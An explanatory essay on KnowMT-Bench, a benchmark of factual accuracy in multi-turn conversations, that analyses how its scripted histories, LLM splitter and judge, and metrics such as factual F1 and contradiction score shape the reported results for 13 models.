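The benchmark has six types of task: two use fixed earlier replies, and in the other four the tested model writes its own. For three of those four, Ye and colleagues also compared different sources of replies while keeping the user's messages the same. The table gives the average score for 17 models as a percentage of the available points, with each requirement weighted by importance.

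| What the model has to do | Own replies | GPT-5.5's replies | No replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember a constraint mentioned in passing | 44.3 | 53.4 | 41.2 |
| Keep track of values that the user revises | 61.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Hold back until formal conditions are met | 56.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

In the first type of task, such as the one about the cat, good replies helped. Ye and colleagues explain that a strong model tends to turn a passing remark into an explicit condition, such as recommending only plants that are safe for pets, which makes the remark easier to find later. In the second type, where the user might change a price four or five times, the models' own replies made results worse, probably because a model's earlier summaries contain outdated prices that it can confuse with the current one. Removing all the replies helped about as much as replacing them with GPT-5.5's. In the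 third type, the source of the replies made little difference.

The effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the first type, DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 13.8 with its own replies to 54.3 with GPT-5.5's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 78.6 to 66.3. GPT-5.5 itself scored within two points of its usual result on all three types when it read the prepared replies, as expected, since it had written both sets. Each model did the tasks only once in this experiment, with a single judge, so small differences mean little.

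These results make it hard to predict how self-generated replies affect the last answer in KnowMT-Bench. Its last questions are self-contained, so the model doesn't need to remember earlier constraints and should benefit less from replies that remind it of them. But a wrong statement in its own earlier reply can still mislead it.

### When scripted questions stop fitting

Researchers had a similar debate about older systems that answer questions about a passage. The system could read either the correct answers to the earlier questions, called gold history, or its own answers to them, called predicted history.

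*Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) compared both with a more realistic test in which people talked to the systems. Crowd workers played the student from QuAC, who cannot see the passage, and asked four systems more than 15,000 questions over 1,446 conversations. The workers and additional annotators judged whether the answers were correct. The automatic scores in the table below measure word overlap with the reference answers, so only their order can be compared with the human judgements.

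| System | Gold history | Predicted history | Predicted history, repaired questions | Conversations with people, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 54.6 | 54.5 | 82.6 |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 81.0 |
| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 | 57.3 | 87.8 |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 87.9 |

All four systems did worse with their own answers in the history, by 6.5 to 15.3 points. GraphFlow ranked ahead of BERT with gold history, but last with predicted history and in the human judgements. This gives limited support for using self-generated histories, at least for ranking, though no automatic method agreed with people about which of two systems was better on more than 70% of passages.

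Predicted history has its own problem, because someone wrote each question to follow the correct answer before it. In one example, the first question is about a band's first song. The correct answer names the song, but the system replies that it cannot answer, so the "it" in the next scripted question, "How did it fare?", refers to nothing. Li and colleagues checked 100 conversations with ExCorD, the best of the four systems, and found that its own answers had made 23% of the questions invalid. Of these, 44% contained a word like "it" that no longer had a clear meaning, 39% no longer fitted the conversation, and the remaining 17% had a different correct answer than before.

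Of the questions with unclear references, 37% came after an open question that the system had answered correctly but differently from the script. These questions therefore referred to something the system had never mentioned.

Li and colleagues tried to repair the unclear references automatically by replacing each pronoun with the name it stood for, but the scores hardly changed, as the table shows. Their tool found only 72% of the invalid questions, and 28% of the questions it flagged were actually valid. However, the scores also did not recover when they used questions that people had rewritten to be self-contained. Most of the drop therefore probably had a cause other than unclear references, such as the loss of correct earlier answers that had helped the system, or errors in the system's own earlier answers.

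KnowMT-Bench largely avoids broken pronouns, because the last questions are self-contained and the lead-in questions usually name their subject, but its conversations can still make little sense. In another worked example from the instructions to Qwen2.5-32B, the first question is "What is the largest commercial bank in the United States?" and the second is "Does Chase offer personal bank accounts?". The second question follows naturally only if the model's first reply names Chase. If the reply names another bank, a person would still understand the second question, and a capable model should too, but the conversation is no longer the natural one that the reviewers approved.

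### Users who react to the replies

What real users ask depends on the replies they get, so a system's answers can affect how hard its own test is. In the original QuAC data, where a person gave the answers, the passage did not contain the answer to 20.2% of the questions. When Li and colleagues had crowd workers talk to BERT, HAM and ExCorD instead, the share rose to between 33% and 35%. With GraphFlow it was 20.6%, apparently because GraphFlow rarely declined to answer, and even its wrong answers gave people something to ask about.

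Users also reject and correct replies. In a constructed example from *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), someone shopping for a light laptop sets a budget and then writes "Not that one." Testers could not script this message without knowing which laptop the model would suggest. None of the patterns in KnowMT-Bench has the user object to a reply, ask for clarification or describe their own situation. Sharding, which splits one request into pieces that the user reveals over several turns, has the same limitation if testers fix the pieces in advance.

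It is hard to tell whether this makes a scripted test too harsh or too lenient. If a model gets the current tax rules wrong in its second reply about UK vehicles, the script still moves on to Northern Ireland. An attentive user might notice the mistake and correct it, and the last answer would then follow a more accurate conversation than in the test. A user who believed the mistake might instead ask a question that relies on it, which could lead the model into more errors.

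Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their setting only approximates real interaction. HalluHard's simulated user does react to the replies, but as a result its conversations don't share a last question. As a compromise, a simulated user could write the middle of the conversation and then end with the scripted question. However, it would have to steer the conversation back to that question, and the return could be more abrupt the more freely it had reacted to the replies.

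## How the last answer is scored against the gold answer

KnowMT-Bench uses two language models to score the last answer. Qwen2.5-32B splits the answer into atomic statements, each making one self-contained claim. The judge, Qwen2.5-14B, then compares the statements with the gold answer.

Counting the words that an answer shares with the gold answer would be simpler, but it is a poor measure of factual accuracy. When Chen and colleagues asked the questions without a conversation, Llama-3.1-8B's answers shared more word sequences with the gold answers than DeepSeek-R1's did (21.2 against 13.2 on ROUGE-L, a common overlap measure), but DeepSeek-R1 had the higher factual score (21.6 against 18.4).

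### Splitting the answer and judging the pieces

The splitter reads the question and the answer. It is instructed to write a separate claim for every item in a list and for every alternative joined by "or", so "bring an insurance certificate or a cover note" should become two claims. All the worked examples in the instructions are medical, although three quarters of the benchmark's questions are legal or financial. One example is also faulty. Its answer gives nine possible causes of abdominal pain, but its list of claims adds a tenth, emotional stress, and leaves out the advice to see a doctor if the pain gets worse.

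The judge then compares each of the model's statements with the whole gold answer to measure correctness, and each must-have fact with the whole model answer to measure completeness. K-QA used only the second comparison.

The judge labels each comparison as entailed, contradicted or neutral. It has separate prompts for entailment and contradiction, and a statement that fails both checks is neutral. In one example, a text names ovarian cysts and ectopic pregnancy as possible causes of a pain, and the claim is that appendicitis can cause it. This is not a contradiction, because the text doesn't rule out other causes. In another, a text advises people with diabetes to limit sweets to once or twice a week, which counts as contradicting the claim that they should avoid sweets.

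Checking each statement against the whole gold answer, and each must-have fact against the whole last answer, takes fewer comparisons than matching every statement with every fact. If the last answer has 10 statements and the gold answer has 4 must-have facts, it takes 10 + 4 = 14 comparisons instead of 10 × 4 = 40. With 20 statements and 10 facts, it takes 30 instead of 200.

Checking each must-have fact against the whole answer can also be more accurate, because a fact may be spread over several sentences. An answer might first explain that the extra documents apply at a Post Office in Northern Ireland and name the documents two sentences later. These sentences entail the must-have fact only when read together. However, the judge has to find the relevant passage in the model's answer, which could be harder when the answer is long.

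When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, Chen and colleagues score only the final answer if there is a clear one. If the model reaches its length limit before giving one, they score the whole reasoning text as the answer, including any ideas the model considered and rejected.

### From verdicts to scores

Write $S$ for the set of statements in the model's answer and $F$ for the set of must-have facts. A plus sign marks the entailed members of a set and a minus sign the contradicted ones, so $S^+$ holds the statements that the gold answer supports and $F^-$ the facts that the model's answer contradicts. Factual precision, recall and F1 are then

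$$P = \frac{|S^+|}{|S|}, \qquad R = \frac{|F^+|}{|F|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall is the same as K-QA's comprehensiveness. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A model therefore can't get a high F1 by writing one safe sentence or by listing everything it knows about the topic.

The contradiction score, which Chen and colleagues call Hallucination F1, has the same form:

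$$P^- = \frac{|S^-|}{|S|}, \qquad R^- = \frac{|F^-|}{|F|}, \qquad C = \frac{2P^-R^-}{P^-+R^-}$$

Lower is better here. An answer that contradicts nothing scores 0.

The benchmark calculates both scores for each answer and then averages them. Calculating F1 from the average precision and recall would give a different number. On single questions, GPT-4o's average precision was 32.2% and its average recall was 41.9%, which have a harmonic mean of 36.4%. Its reported F1 is 29.0%, because many answers score high on one measure and low on the other.

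Two more measures relate the length of the answer to its content. With $T$ for the number of tokens in the answer, they are

$$D_f = \frac{T}{|F^+|}, \qquad D_h = \frac{T}{|F^-|}$$

$D_f$ is the number of tokens per correct fact, and lower is better. $D_h$ is the number of tokens per contradicted fact. Chen and colleagues treat a higher $D_h$ as better because it means fewer errors per token.

$D_f$ is undefined if an answer covers no must-have facts, and $D_h$ is undefined if it contradicts none. In either case, the benchmark uses the largest value of that measure found in the dataset, which is the worst score for $D_f$ and the best for $D_h$.

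The rule lets a single answer change $D_h$ a lot, because many answers contradict nothing. Suppose two of ten answers contradict one fact each, and they are 200 and 600 tokens long. The other eight answers get the value 600, and the average is 560. If the longer of the two faulty answers had 800 tokens instead, the eight would get the value 800 and the average would rise to 740, even though the other nine answers stayed the same.

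This measure can be misleading because it can improve while the contradiction score gets worse. When Chen and colleagues doubled the length limit for the reasoning model QwQ-32B to 2,048 tokens, its tokens per contradicted fact on single questions improved from 918 to 1,545, but its contradiction score worsened from 2.8% to 3.8%.

### A worked example

Take an invented question with four must-have facts. Answer A has 200 tokens and 10 statements, of which the gold answer supports three and contradicts one. It covers two of the facts and contradicts a third. Its precision is 3/10 and its recall 2/4, so

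$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 + 0.5} = 0.375$$

For the contradiction score, the two shares are 1/10 and 1/4:

$$C = \frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 0.25}{0.1 + 0.25} \approx 0.143$$

Answer B is identical except for six more statements, which add 120 tokens. They are all true, but the gold answer doesn't mention them, so the judge marks them neutral.

| Measure | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
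| Statements | 10 | 16 |
| Factual precision | 0.300 | 0.188 |
| Factual recall | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Factual F1 | 0.375 | 0.273 |
| Contradiction score | 0.143 | 0.100 |
| Tokens per correct fact | 100 | 160 |
| Tokens per contradicted fact | 200 | 320 |

A and B contain exactly the same mistake, but B's F1 is more than a quarter lower than A's, and B does better on both error measures. If earlier turns lead a model to write longer answers, the extra length alone could lower its F1 and make its errors look rarer.

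Another must-have fact can offset the penalty for a longer answer. Suppose that one of B's six added statements covers a third must-have fact and the other five are neutral. Precision is then 4/16 and recall is 3/4, so F1 is 0.375, the same as for A. A model that finds one more must-have fact but also adds five true, neutral statements therefore scores no higher. Whether that is fair depends on how much the reader minds the extra statements.

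The score also depends on how finely the splitter cuts the text. If it cut each of A's six neutral statements in two, A would have 16 statements and an F1 of 0.273, the same as B, even though the answer's text had not changed. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found this kind of effect when comparing several splitting methods on the same set of biographies. The methods produced different numbers of claims and different precision scores, and a higher score did not necessarily mean that a method had split the text well.

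F1 also treats neutral and contradicted statements alike, so it needs to be read together with the contradiction score. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an answer has ten statements and covers five of ten facts. If the other five statements are neutral, F1 is 0.5 and the contradiction score is 0. If they contradict the remaining five facts, F1 stays at 0.5 but the contradiction score rises to 0.5.

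### Statements that the gold answer doesn't cover

Most of what current models write falls into the neutral category. On single questions, the gold answers supported 32.2% of GPT-4o's statements on average and contradicted 3.5%, leaving about 64% neutral. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, a newer model, the neutral share is about 72%. The judge is instructed not to use its own knowledge, so it cannot tell whether a neutral statement is true or false.

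This can affect which model scores higher. On single questions, Gemini-3.1-Pro covered 57% of the must-have facts and GPT-4o covered 42%. About the same share of each model's statements contradicted the gold answers. But GPT-4o had a slightly higher F1 (29.0% against 28.2%) because more of its statements matched the gold answers. A patient who wants every important warning might well prefer Gemini-3.1-Pro.

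Chen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which Qwen-2.5-7B had to name the two most prevalent short-term debt instruments in the money market. The gold answer is a single line naming Treasury bills and commercial paper. Without retrieved documents, the model named both and got an F1 of about 0.62. With them, it named both again but added details such as the denominations of Treasury bills, and its F1 fell to about 0.125, although Chen and colleagues consider this answer technically correct. A score that low would result if, for example, the answer covered both facts but the judge found support for only one of its 15 statements.

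They attribute the drop to a change of emphasis, saying the details distract from the point that these two instruments are the most prevalent. That is not very convincing, because both answers open with that point. The extra details are a more likely reason, perhaps together with some inconsistent verdicts from the judge.

A false statement also counts as neutral if the gold answer has nothing on the subject, as with the optional facts trimmed from K-QA's answers. An invented £10 handling fee for taxing a vehicle would lower precision as much as a true remark about opening hours, and could only reduce the share of contradicted statements, because it adds to the total number of statements. Finding such inventions requires checking claims against outside sources, as HalluHard does. Longer gold answers would cover more of what models write, but they would take longer to prepare and still couldn't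 cover everything a model might mention.

### Reading the last answer without the history

Neither the splitter nor the judge sees the earlier turns, which causes two problems.

One is the penalty for not repeating a fact, as with the insurance certificate for UK vehicle tax. In the worked example, suppose the model had already given one of the two covered facts in an earlier reply, so it leaves that statement out of answer A. The answer then has nine statements, two of them entailed, and covers one of the four facts. F1 falls from 0.375 to 0.235.

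Judging each must-have fact against all of the model's replies in the conversation would give an estimate of how often this happens. Any fact that appears in an earlier reply but not in the last would then count as information the model didn't repeat, rather than as a gap in its knowledge. This method would be too generous to replace the normal score, because someone who asks directly which documents to bring may reasonably expect the complete list in the reply. But it would put an upper limit on how much of a drop in recall comes from avoiding repetition.

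The other problem is that some phrases make sense only in the conversation. A model might explain in its second reply that drivers can pay vehicle tax online, by phone or at a Post Office, and begin its last answer with "For the third option, you also need a paper insurance certificate." Someone who has read the conversation would understand this, but the splitter gets only the question and the last answer, so it might produce the statement "The third option requires a paper insurance certificate." The judge may well label this "neutral", because the statement doesn't identify the third option. This problem can lower only the multi-turn score, since a model that gets the question alone has no earlier list to refer to.

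Checking statements out of context can also make a bad answer look good. FActScore, a measure of factual precision, splits a text into atomic facts and checks each one separately against a source such as Wikipedia. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph about "Dick Hanley" that combines facts about an American football figure and a swimmer of the same name. Wikipedia supports each fact, so the paragraph scores 100%, even though it describes a man who never existed. This is less likely in KnowMT-Bench, because its judge checks statements against one gold answer on one topic. But if splitting a sentence removes a condition such as "at a Post Office", the resulting statement could still match the gold answer when the original sentence would not.

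### How often the scorer agrees with people

Chen and colleagues checked both stages by hand on 100 answers from four models, some given in conversations and some to single questions. The splitter left out 5.9% of the statements that people found. Its statement counts differed from theirs by 18.1% on average, roughly the difference between 10 statements and 12 if the error is defined in the usual way. The researchers attribute this mainly to the splitter failing to separate claims that people would have separated. They report the same two figures for the answers of Qwen2.5-14B alone, so one pair may be a copying error, but the averages over the four models are close, at 5.6% and 17.9%.

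For the second stage, three people independently labelled 1,687 comparisons as entailed, contradicted or neutral. Their agreement was 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two people. This is fairly good, but low enough that the right verdict is often debatable. The judge matched the majority label, which was treated as correct, in 83% of cases. Its F1 was 83.6%, which here measures the judge's verdicts and not the facts in an answer.

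Each annotator agreed more closely with the majority, with a kappa of about 0.80, partly because the annotator's own vote was one of the three that decided it.

The results for K-QA were similar. Manes and colleagues had three physicians label 402 statements, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.70. GPT-4, the judge in that test, matched the physicians' majority verdict for 83.0% of the statements.

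An accuracy of 83% sounds high, but each answer needs many verdicts. The 100 answers in the check needed about 17 each, so the judge got nearly three per answer wrong. Over 801 questions, many of these errors cancel out, but they still affect the result. Let $q$ be the true share of supported statements, $\alpha$ the probability that the judge accepts a supported statement and $\beta$ the probability that it wrongly accepts an unsupported one. The measured precision is then

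$$\hat{P} = \alpha q + \beta(1-q) = \beta + (\alpha - \beta)\,q$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.85 and $\beta$ is 0.15, a true drop of 5 percentage points is measured as a drop of 3.5 points. So a judge that makes the same kinds of errors in both conditions will understate a real change.

A judge whose error rates differ between conditions could also make precision appear to change when it hasn't. If $q$ is 0.3 in both conditions but $\beta$ rises from 0.15 to 0.17 for answers given in a conversation, perhaps because they are longer, measured precision increases by 1.4 points. This matters because the differences between the two conditions are often just a few points. Chen and colleagues report the judge's accuracy for each model but not for each condition, although their sample includes both.

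Accuracy on each model's answers gives no sign that the judge favours its own family. It was between 81% and 85% for all four models, lowest for the answers that Qwen2.5-14B had written itself, and the differences were not statistically significant. This doesn't fully rule out favouritism, because the judge could be wrong equally often about two models while its errors mostly help one and hurt the other. Comparing how often it was too generous and too strict with each model would settle this, and the human labels needed for that already exist.

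Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote would probably not help much. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tried this on a different task, picking the better of two replies. The smallest judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. Combining different models also helped less than it would have if their errors were independent.

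### What happens when the judge changes

Qwen2.5-14B matched the majority more often than two larger models did on the 1,687 comparisons. GPT-4o matched it in 81% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 76%. Chen and colleagues suggest that large models may overthink a simple decision. Yang and colleagues also found that size doesn't reliably predict accuracy. On one of their datasets, a judge with 32 billion parameters was no more accurate than one with 1.7 billion.

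To see how much the choice matters, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same answers from four models. The table gives factual F1 on single questions, in percent.

| Tested model | Qwen2.5-14B as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.0 | 38.1 | +9.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.3 | 33.8 | +9.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 24.3 | 32.4 | +8.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.1 | 33.0 | +8.9 |

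With GPT-4o as the judge, its own score rose by nine points, but so did the other models' scores, so there is little sign that it favoured itself. It was more likely to find a match between two texts. It was also more likely to find a conflict, and the contradiction scores of all four models rose. It therefore probably gave fewer neutral verdicts.

Replacing the judge hardly changed the ranking of the eight averages, one per model and condition. The rank correlation between the two judges was 0.95, where 1 means the same order. Replacing the splitter with GPT-4o left the order unchanged and raised GPT-4o's F1 on single questions only from 29.0% to 29.5%.

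GPT-4o's F1 of 29% is therefore specific to this test. Another judge, which agrees with people almost as often, gives the same answers 38%. That difference is about twice the gap between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Anyone who tests a new model with a new judge and compares the result with the published figures could mistake the effect of changing the judge for progress. Scores are comparable only if the judge, the splitter and their instructions are the same.

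A similar pattern appeared in *Omni-Persona* (2026), which tests how well multimodal models personalise their answers. A new judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave most of the 11 models lower scores than the original judge had. The two judges' rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.91 for overall accuracy, but only 0.66 for recall on answerable questions.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three possible effects of replacing a judge with a new one: the whole scale can shift, the order of the items can change, or the judge can stop distinguishing between items. They had older and newer versions of three open models grade the same research proposals. One newer version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each. A simple correction can fix a shifted scale, but no formula can recover the original order or the lost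 distinctions from the new scores.

Changing the judge in KnowMT-Bench seems mostly to have shifted the scale, but eight averages are weak evidence about individual answers. In a case that Zhang and Yang classify as mainly a shifted scale, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% still changed. They recommend testing a new judge on about 200 gradings of a fixed set of items before relying on it. For KnowMT-Bench, the 1,687 comparisons with human labels could be used for this test.

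With either judge, all four models had a lower F1 after a conversation, but the size of the drop depended more on the judge than the ranking did. GPT-4o's F1 fell by 0.9 points with Qwen2.5-14B as the judge and by 0.2 points with GPT-4o as the judge. Its contradiction score rose from 2.3% to 2.5% with Qwen2.5-14B but fell from 3.4% to 3.1% with GPT-4o. For the other three models, contradictions increased with both judges. Drops of four or five points, like DeepSeek-V3's, are about the same size with either judge, but a change of less than one point could easily come from the scoring.

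## What changes when the same question ends a conversation

Chen and colleagues tested 13 models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba on all 801 questions. Each model answered every question twice, once with the question alone and once at the end of a conversation in which the model had written the earlier replies. The settings were the same both times, with no random word choice and at most 1,024 tokens per reply.

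Most models scored lower at the end of a conversation. The table shows six of them, ordered by how far their factual F1 fell. F1 and the contradiction score are percentages, and the first number in each cell is for the question asked by itself.

| Model | Factual F1 | Contradiction score | Tokens per correct fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.3 → 19.5 | 3.2 → 3.5 | 339 → 444 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.1 → 21.4 | 3.5 → 4.3 | 324 → 438 |
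| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 23.4 → 22.1 | 3.0 → 4.3 | 674 → 697 |
| GPT-4o | 29.0 → 28.1 | 2.3 → 2.5 | 226 → 255 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 28.2 → 27.9 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 280 → 303 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4 → 18.7 | 4.0 → 4.2 | 404 → 474 |

The average F1 across the 13 models fell from 23.6 to 21.9, a relative drop of about 7%. DeepSeek-V3 had the largest drop, losing a fifth of its score. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model whose F1 rose.

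### Which changes are larger than chance

Chen and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the two conditions question by question. For each question $i$, let $d_i$ be the score at the end of the conversation minus the score for the question by itself. The test discards questions with $d_i = 0$, ranks the rest by the size of the change, and adds up the ranks of the questions whose scores fell:

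$$W^- = \sum_{i:\, d_i < 0} \text{rank}(|d_i|)$$

If the conversation makes no systematic difference, this sum should be close to the corresponding sum for questions whose scores rose. A much larger $W^-$ is evidence that the conversation lowers the score.

| Measure | Direction tested | Models that moved that way | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual F1 | down | 12 of 13 | 9 |
| Contradiction score | up | 11 of 13 | 3 |
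| Tokens per correct fact | up | 12 of 13 | 11 |
| Tokens per contradicted fact | up | 10 of 13 | 10 |

The F1 result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the conversation had no effect, tests on 13 models would produce fewer than one significant drop on average, but there were nine. Four of these, for DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and the largest and smallest Qwen-2.5 models, are significant at the 0.1% level. The evidence for the other five is weaker. The tests are one-sided, and Chen and colleagues chose the directions to match the trends in their main results. Two-sided tests would double the p-values, and the drop for Qwen-2.5-14B, with a p-value of 0.03, would no longer be significant.

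The drops for GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Pro are not significant. Gemini-3.1-Pro's drop is about a third of a point, and the two versions of the KnowMT-Bench paper differ by more than that for some models. For example, the first version gives DeepSeek-V3 an F1 of 23.8 on single questions, and the revised version gives it 24.3.

The last row of the table is weak evidence, even though all ten increases are significant. Many answers contain no contradictions, and the benchmark assigns them the largest value in the dataset. If it computes this maximum separately for each condition, one extreme answer can shift the values for hundreds of questions in the same direction. The p-values fit this explanation, because all 13 round to either 0.00 or 1.00.

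### Precision fell and recall hardly changed

Precision, the share of statements that the gold answer supports, fell in all 13 models, from an average of 23.4% to 20.3%. Recall, the share of must-have facts that the answer covers, rose in eight models and fell in five, and its average rose from 43.3% to 43.6%. The next table gives the changes in percentage points for the same six models, together with the two shares that make up the contradiction score.

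| Model | Precision | Recall | Statements contradicted | Must-have facts contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −5.2 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | −0.4 | −5.3 | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| GPT-4o | −3.1 | +0.7 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.2 | −2.0 | −0.1 | +1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.6 | +2.0 | −4.8 | +0.9 |
| Average of all 13 | −3.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +1.1 |

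DeepSeek-V3 covered almost exactly the same share of must-have facts in both conditions. Its F1 fell because those facts came with more material that the gold answer doesn't support. If the number of supported statements also stayed the same, the fall in precision implies that the total number of statements grew by about a third:

$$\frac{|S_{\text{conversation}}|}{|S_{\text{alone}}|} = \frac{P_{\text{alone}}}{P_{\text{conversation}}} = \frac{21.0}{15.8} \approx 1.33$$

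This is close to the 31% increase in its tokens per correct fact. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 10% more statements, and its tokens per correct fact rose by 13%. The two figures are further apart for Llama-3.3-70B, at 17% and 35%, so its statements may also have become wordier.

Very little of the added material contradicted the gold answers. The share of contradicted statements changed by less than 0.6 percentage points in 11 of the 13 models. In the other two, it rose for Gemini-2.5-Pro and fell from 12.0% to 7.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Statements that the gold answer neither supports nor contradicts rose from about 72% to 75% of the average answer.

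These figures are in some doubt because the first version of the paper has the labels of the two contradiction columns the other way round. If the first version is right, contradicted statements rose by 1.1 points on average, about a third of the fall in precision. Neutral statements would still account for the rest.

If a model describes the UK's current vehicle taxes in its second reply and is then asked about Northern Ireland, it might name the right documents but also repeat who is exempt from paying. The extra details would lower precision without changing recall, whether they were true or false.

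Word overlap with the gold answers also fell in all 13 models. DeepSeek-V3's ROUGE-L score, for example, fell from 16.5 to 13.1. This doesn't help much to distinguish the two cases, because padding an answer with true sentences also lowers its overlap with a short reference.

### The two Gemini models lost coverage

The pattern is different for Google's models. To estimate roughly how much precision and recall each contribute to a drop in F1, one can take the harmonic mean of a model's average precision and average recall, then change only one of them to its value at the end of the conversation. The results differ from the benchmark's own F1, which averages over individual answers, but they show which component contributes more to the drop.

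| Model | Effect of the change in precision | Effect of the change in recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −5.5 | −0.0 |
| GPT-4o | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.1 | −0.4 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro covered 57% of the must-have facts when it got the question by itself and 52% when the question came at the end of a conversation. Padding can't explain this drop, because extra statements don't remove facts from an answer. The model may have become less accurate, or it may have left out facts it had already given the user. Both Gemini models cover more must-have facts than the other models, so their earlier replies probably also contain more of what the last question asks for.

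Average recall did not fall for the other models, so they probably didn't often leave out facts because they had already mentioned them. However, longer answers may have added enough new facts to hide some omissions.

### What this means for factual capability

Chen and colleagues note that recall improved in most models, and suggest that conversations lead models to be more comprehensive but less precise. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they conclude that the models' factual capability declines in conversation. They read the F1 results as a significant decline in factual coverage, and write that comprehensive recall becomes harder to maintain as the conversation gets deeper. The recall figures don't support this for most models.

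Still, the drop in F1 partly reflects worse answers. A user who asks which two documents to bring to the Post Office is worse off if the answer is a third longer and contains the same facts. Some of the additional statements may also be false in ways that a comparison with the gold answer can't reveal. But the scores aren't evidence that most of the models knew less, or were less able to recall the essential facts, at the end of a conversation.

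The share of must-have facts that the answer contradicts is better evidence of a factual problem. It rose for 12 of the 13 models, by 1.1 points on average. With 5.6 must-have facts per question, that is about one more contradicted fact in every 16 answers. The increase is small, but a wrong dose or deadline matters more than an unnecessary sentence. Longer answers probably explain part of the increase.

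The contradiction score hardly reflects this increase, rising significantly only in Gemini-2.5-Pro, Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a floor effect. Most answers score zero in both conditions, so the test discards most questions, leaving little data.

That is a reasonable explanation for part of the result, and the formula supports it. The contradiction score is a harmonic mean, so it is zero whenever either of its two shares is zero. If the judge finds that an answer conflicts with a must-have fact but marks none of the answer's statements as contradicted, the answer gets the same score as one with no errors.

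But the p-values seem inconsistent with Chen and colleagues' other claim, that where scores did change, they consistently moved towards more contradictions. The test ignores unchanged questions, so if only five questions had changed and all five had got worse, the p-value would already be $1/2^5 \approx 0.03$. The actual values are 0.35 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.24 for GPT-4o, so a good number of these models' answers must have improved while others got worse.

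The count across models is more informative. If each model's contradiction score were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more of the 13 would rise only about 1% of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because all the models answered the same questions and several come from the same family. Contradictions probably do increase slightly in general, but the tests can't establish an increase for most individual models.

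### Larger models

Chen and colleagues find that larger models generally do better than smaller ones from the same family. This is true when the questions are asked on their own, but the order changes when they come at the end of a conversation, as it does for the four sizes of Qwen-2.5.

| Parameters | F1, question by itself | F1, end of conversation | Recall, end of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
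| 7 billion | 19.9 | 17.7 | 36.3 |
| 14 billion | 22.8 | 21.6 | 38.8 |
| 32 billion | 22.9 | 22.1 | 40.8 |
| 72 billion | 24.3 | 20.3 | 44.3 |

The largest model has the highest F1 on single questions but ranks third when the same questions end a conversation. It still covers the most must-have facts, but its precision drops from 22.9% to 17.8%, the largest fall in the family. Judged by F1, the model with 32 billion parameters is the best choice for conversations, though the largest is better for users who care most about completeness.

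Llama-3.3-70B led Llama-3.1-8B by 5.6 points on single questions and by 2.7 points when the same questions ended a conversation. The gap between GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed at about two points. So larger models aren't reliably less affected by a conversation.

### Reasoning models and the length limit

Three of the models, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Gemini-2.5-Pro, write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Two of them have a closely related model that doesn't. QwQ-32B had a lower F1 than Qwen-2.5-32B both on single questions (21.3 against 22.9) and after a conversation (19.3 against 22.1). DeepSeek-R1 had a lower F1 than DeepSeek-V3 on single questions (21.6 against 24.3) but a slightly higher one after a conversation (19.9 against 19.5). Chen and colleagues see no factual advantage in reasoning.

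DeepSeek-R1 covered more must-have facts than DeepSeek-V3 in both conditions, but it scored lower on F1 because an even smaller share of its statements matched the gold answers. The comparison may therefore reflect answer length more than the models' accuracy.

The limit of 1,024 tokens could also put reasoning models at a disadvantage, because they can run out of tokens before reaching an answer. To test this, Chen and colleagues doubled the limit for QwQ-32B. Its F1 fell further, to 20.2 on single questions and 17.6 after a conversation, and they conclude that the original limit was sufficient.

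Another result from the same test suggests that the limit did matter. With the original limit, QwQ-32B was the only one of the 13 models that used fewer tokens per correct fact after a conversation (468, down from 526). With the higher limit, its figure rose from 699 to 807, in line with the other models. The original limit had apparently cut off much of the extra text that QwQ-32B produced after a conversation. It may have done the same to other models that write long answers, in which case the benchmark understates how much longer their answers become. Letting the models finish, and reporting how many replies reach the limit, would help show whether this happened.

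### Newer models

Gemini-3.1-Pro, the most recent model in the experiment, had an F1 nearly five points higher than its predecessor, Gemini-2.5-Pro, on single questions and nearly six points higher after a conversation. Chen and colleagues describe this as stronger factual capability. On single questions, though, both models covered 57% of the must-have facts. The newer one scored higher because it was more concise, using 280 tokens per correct fact compared with 674.

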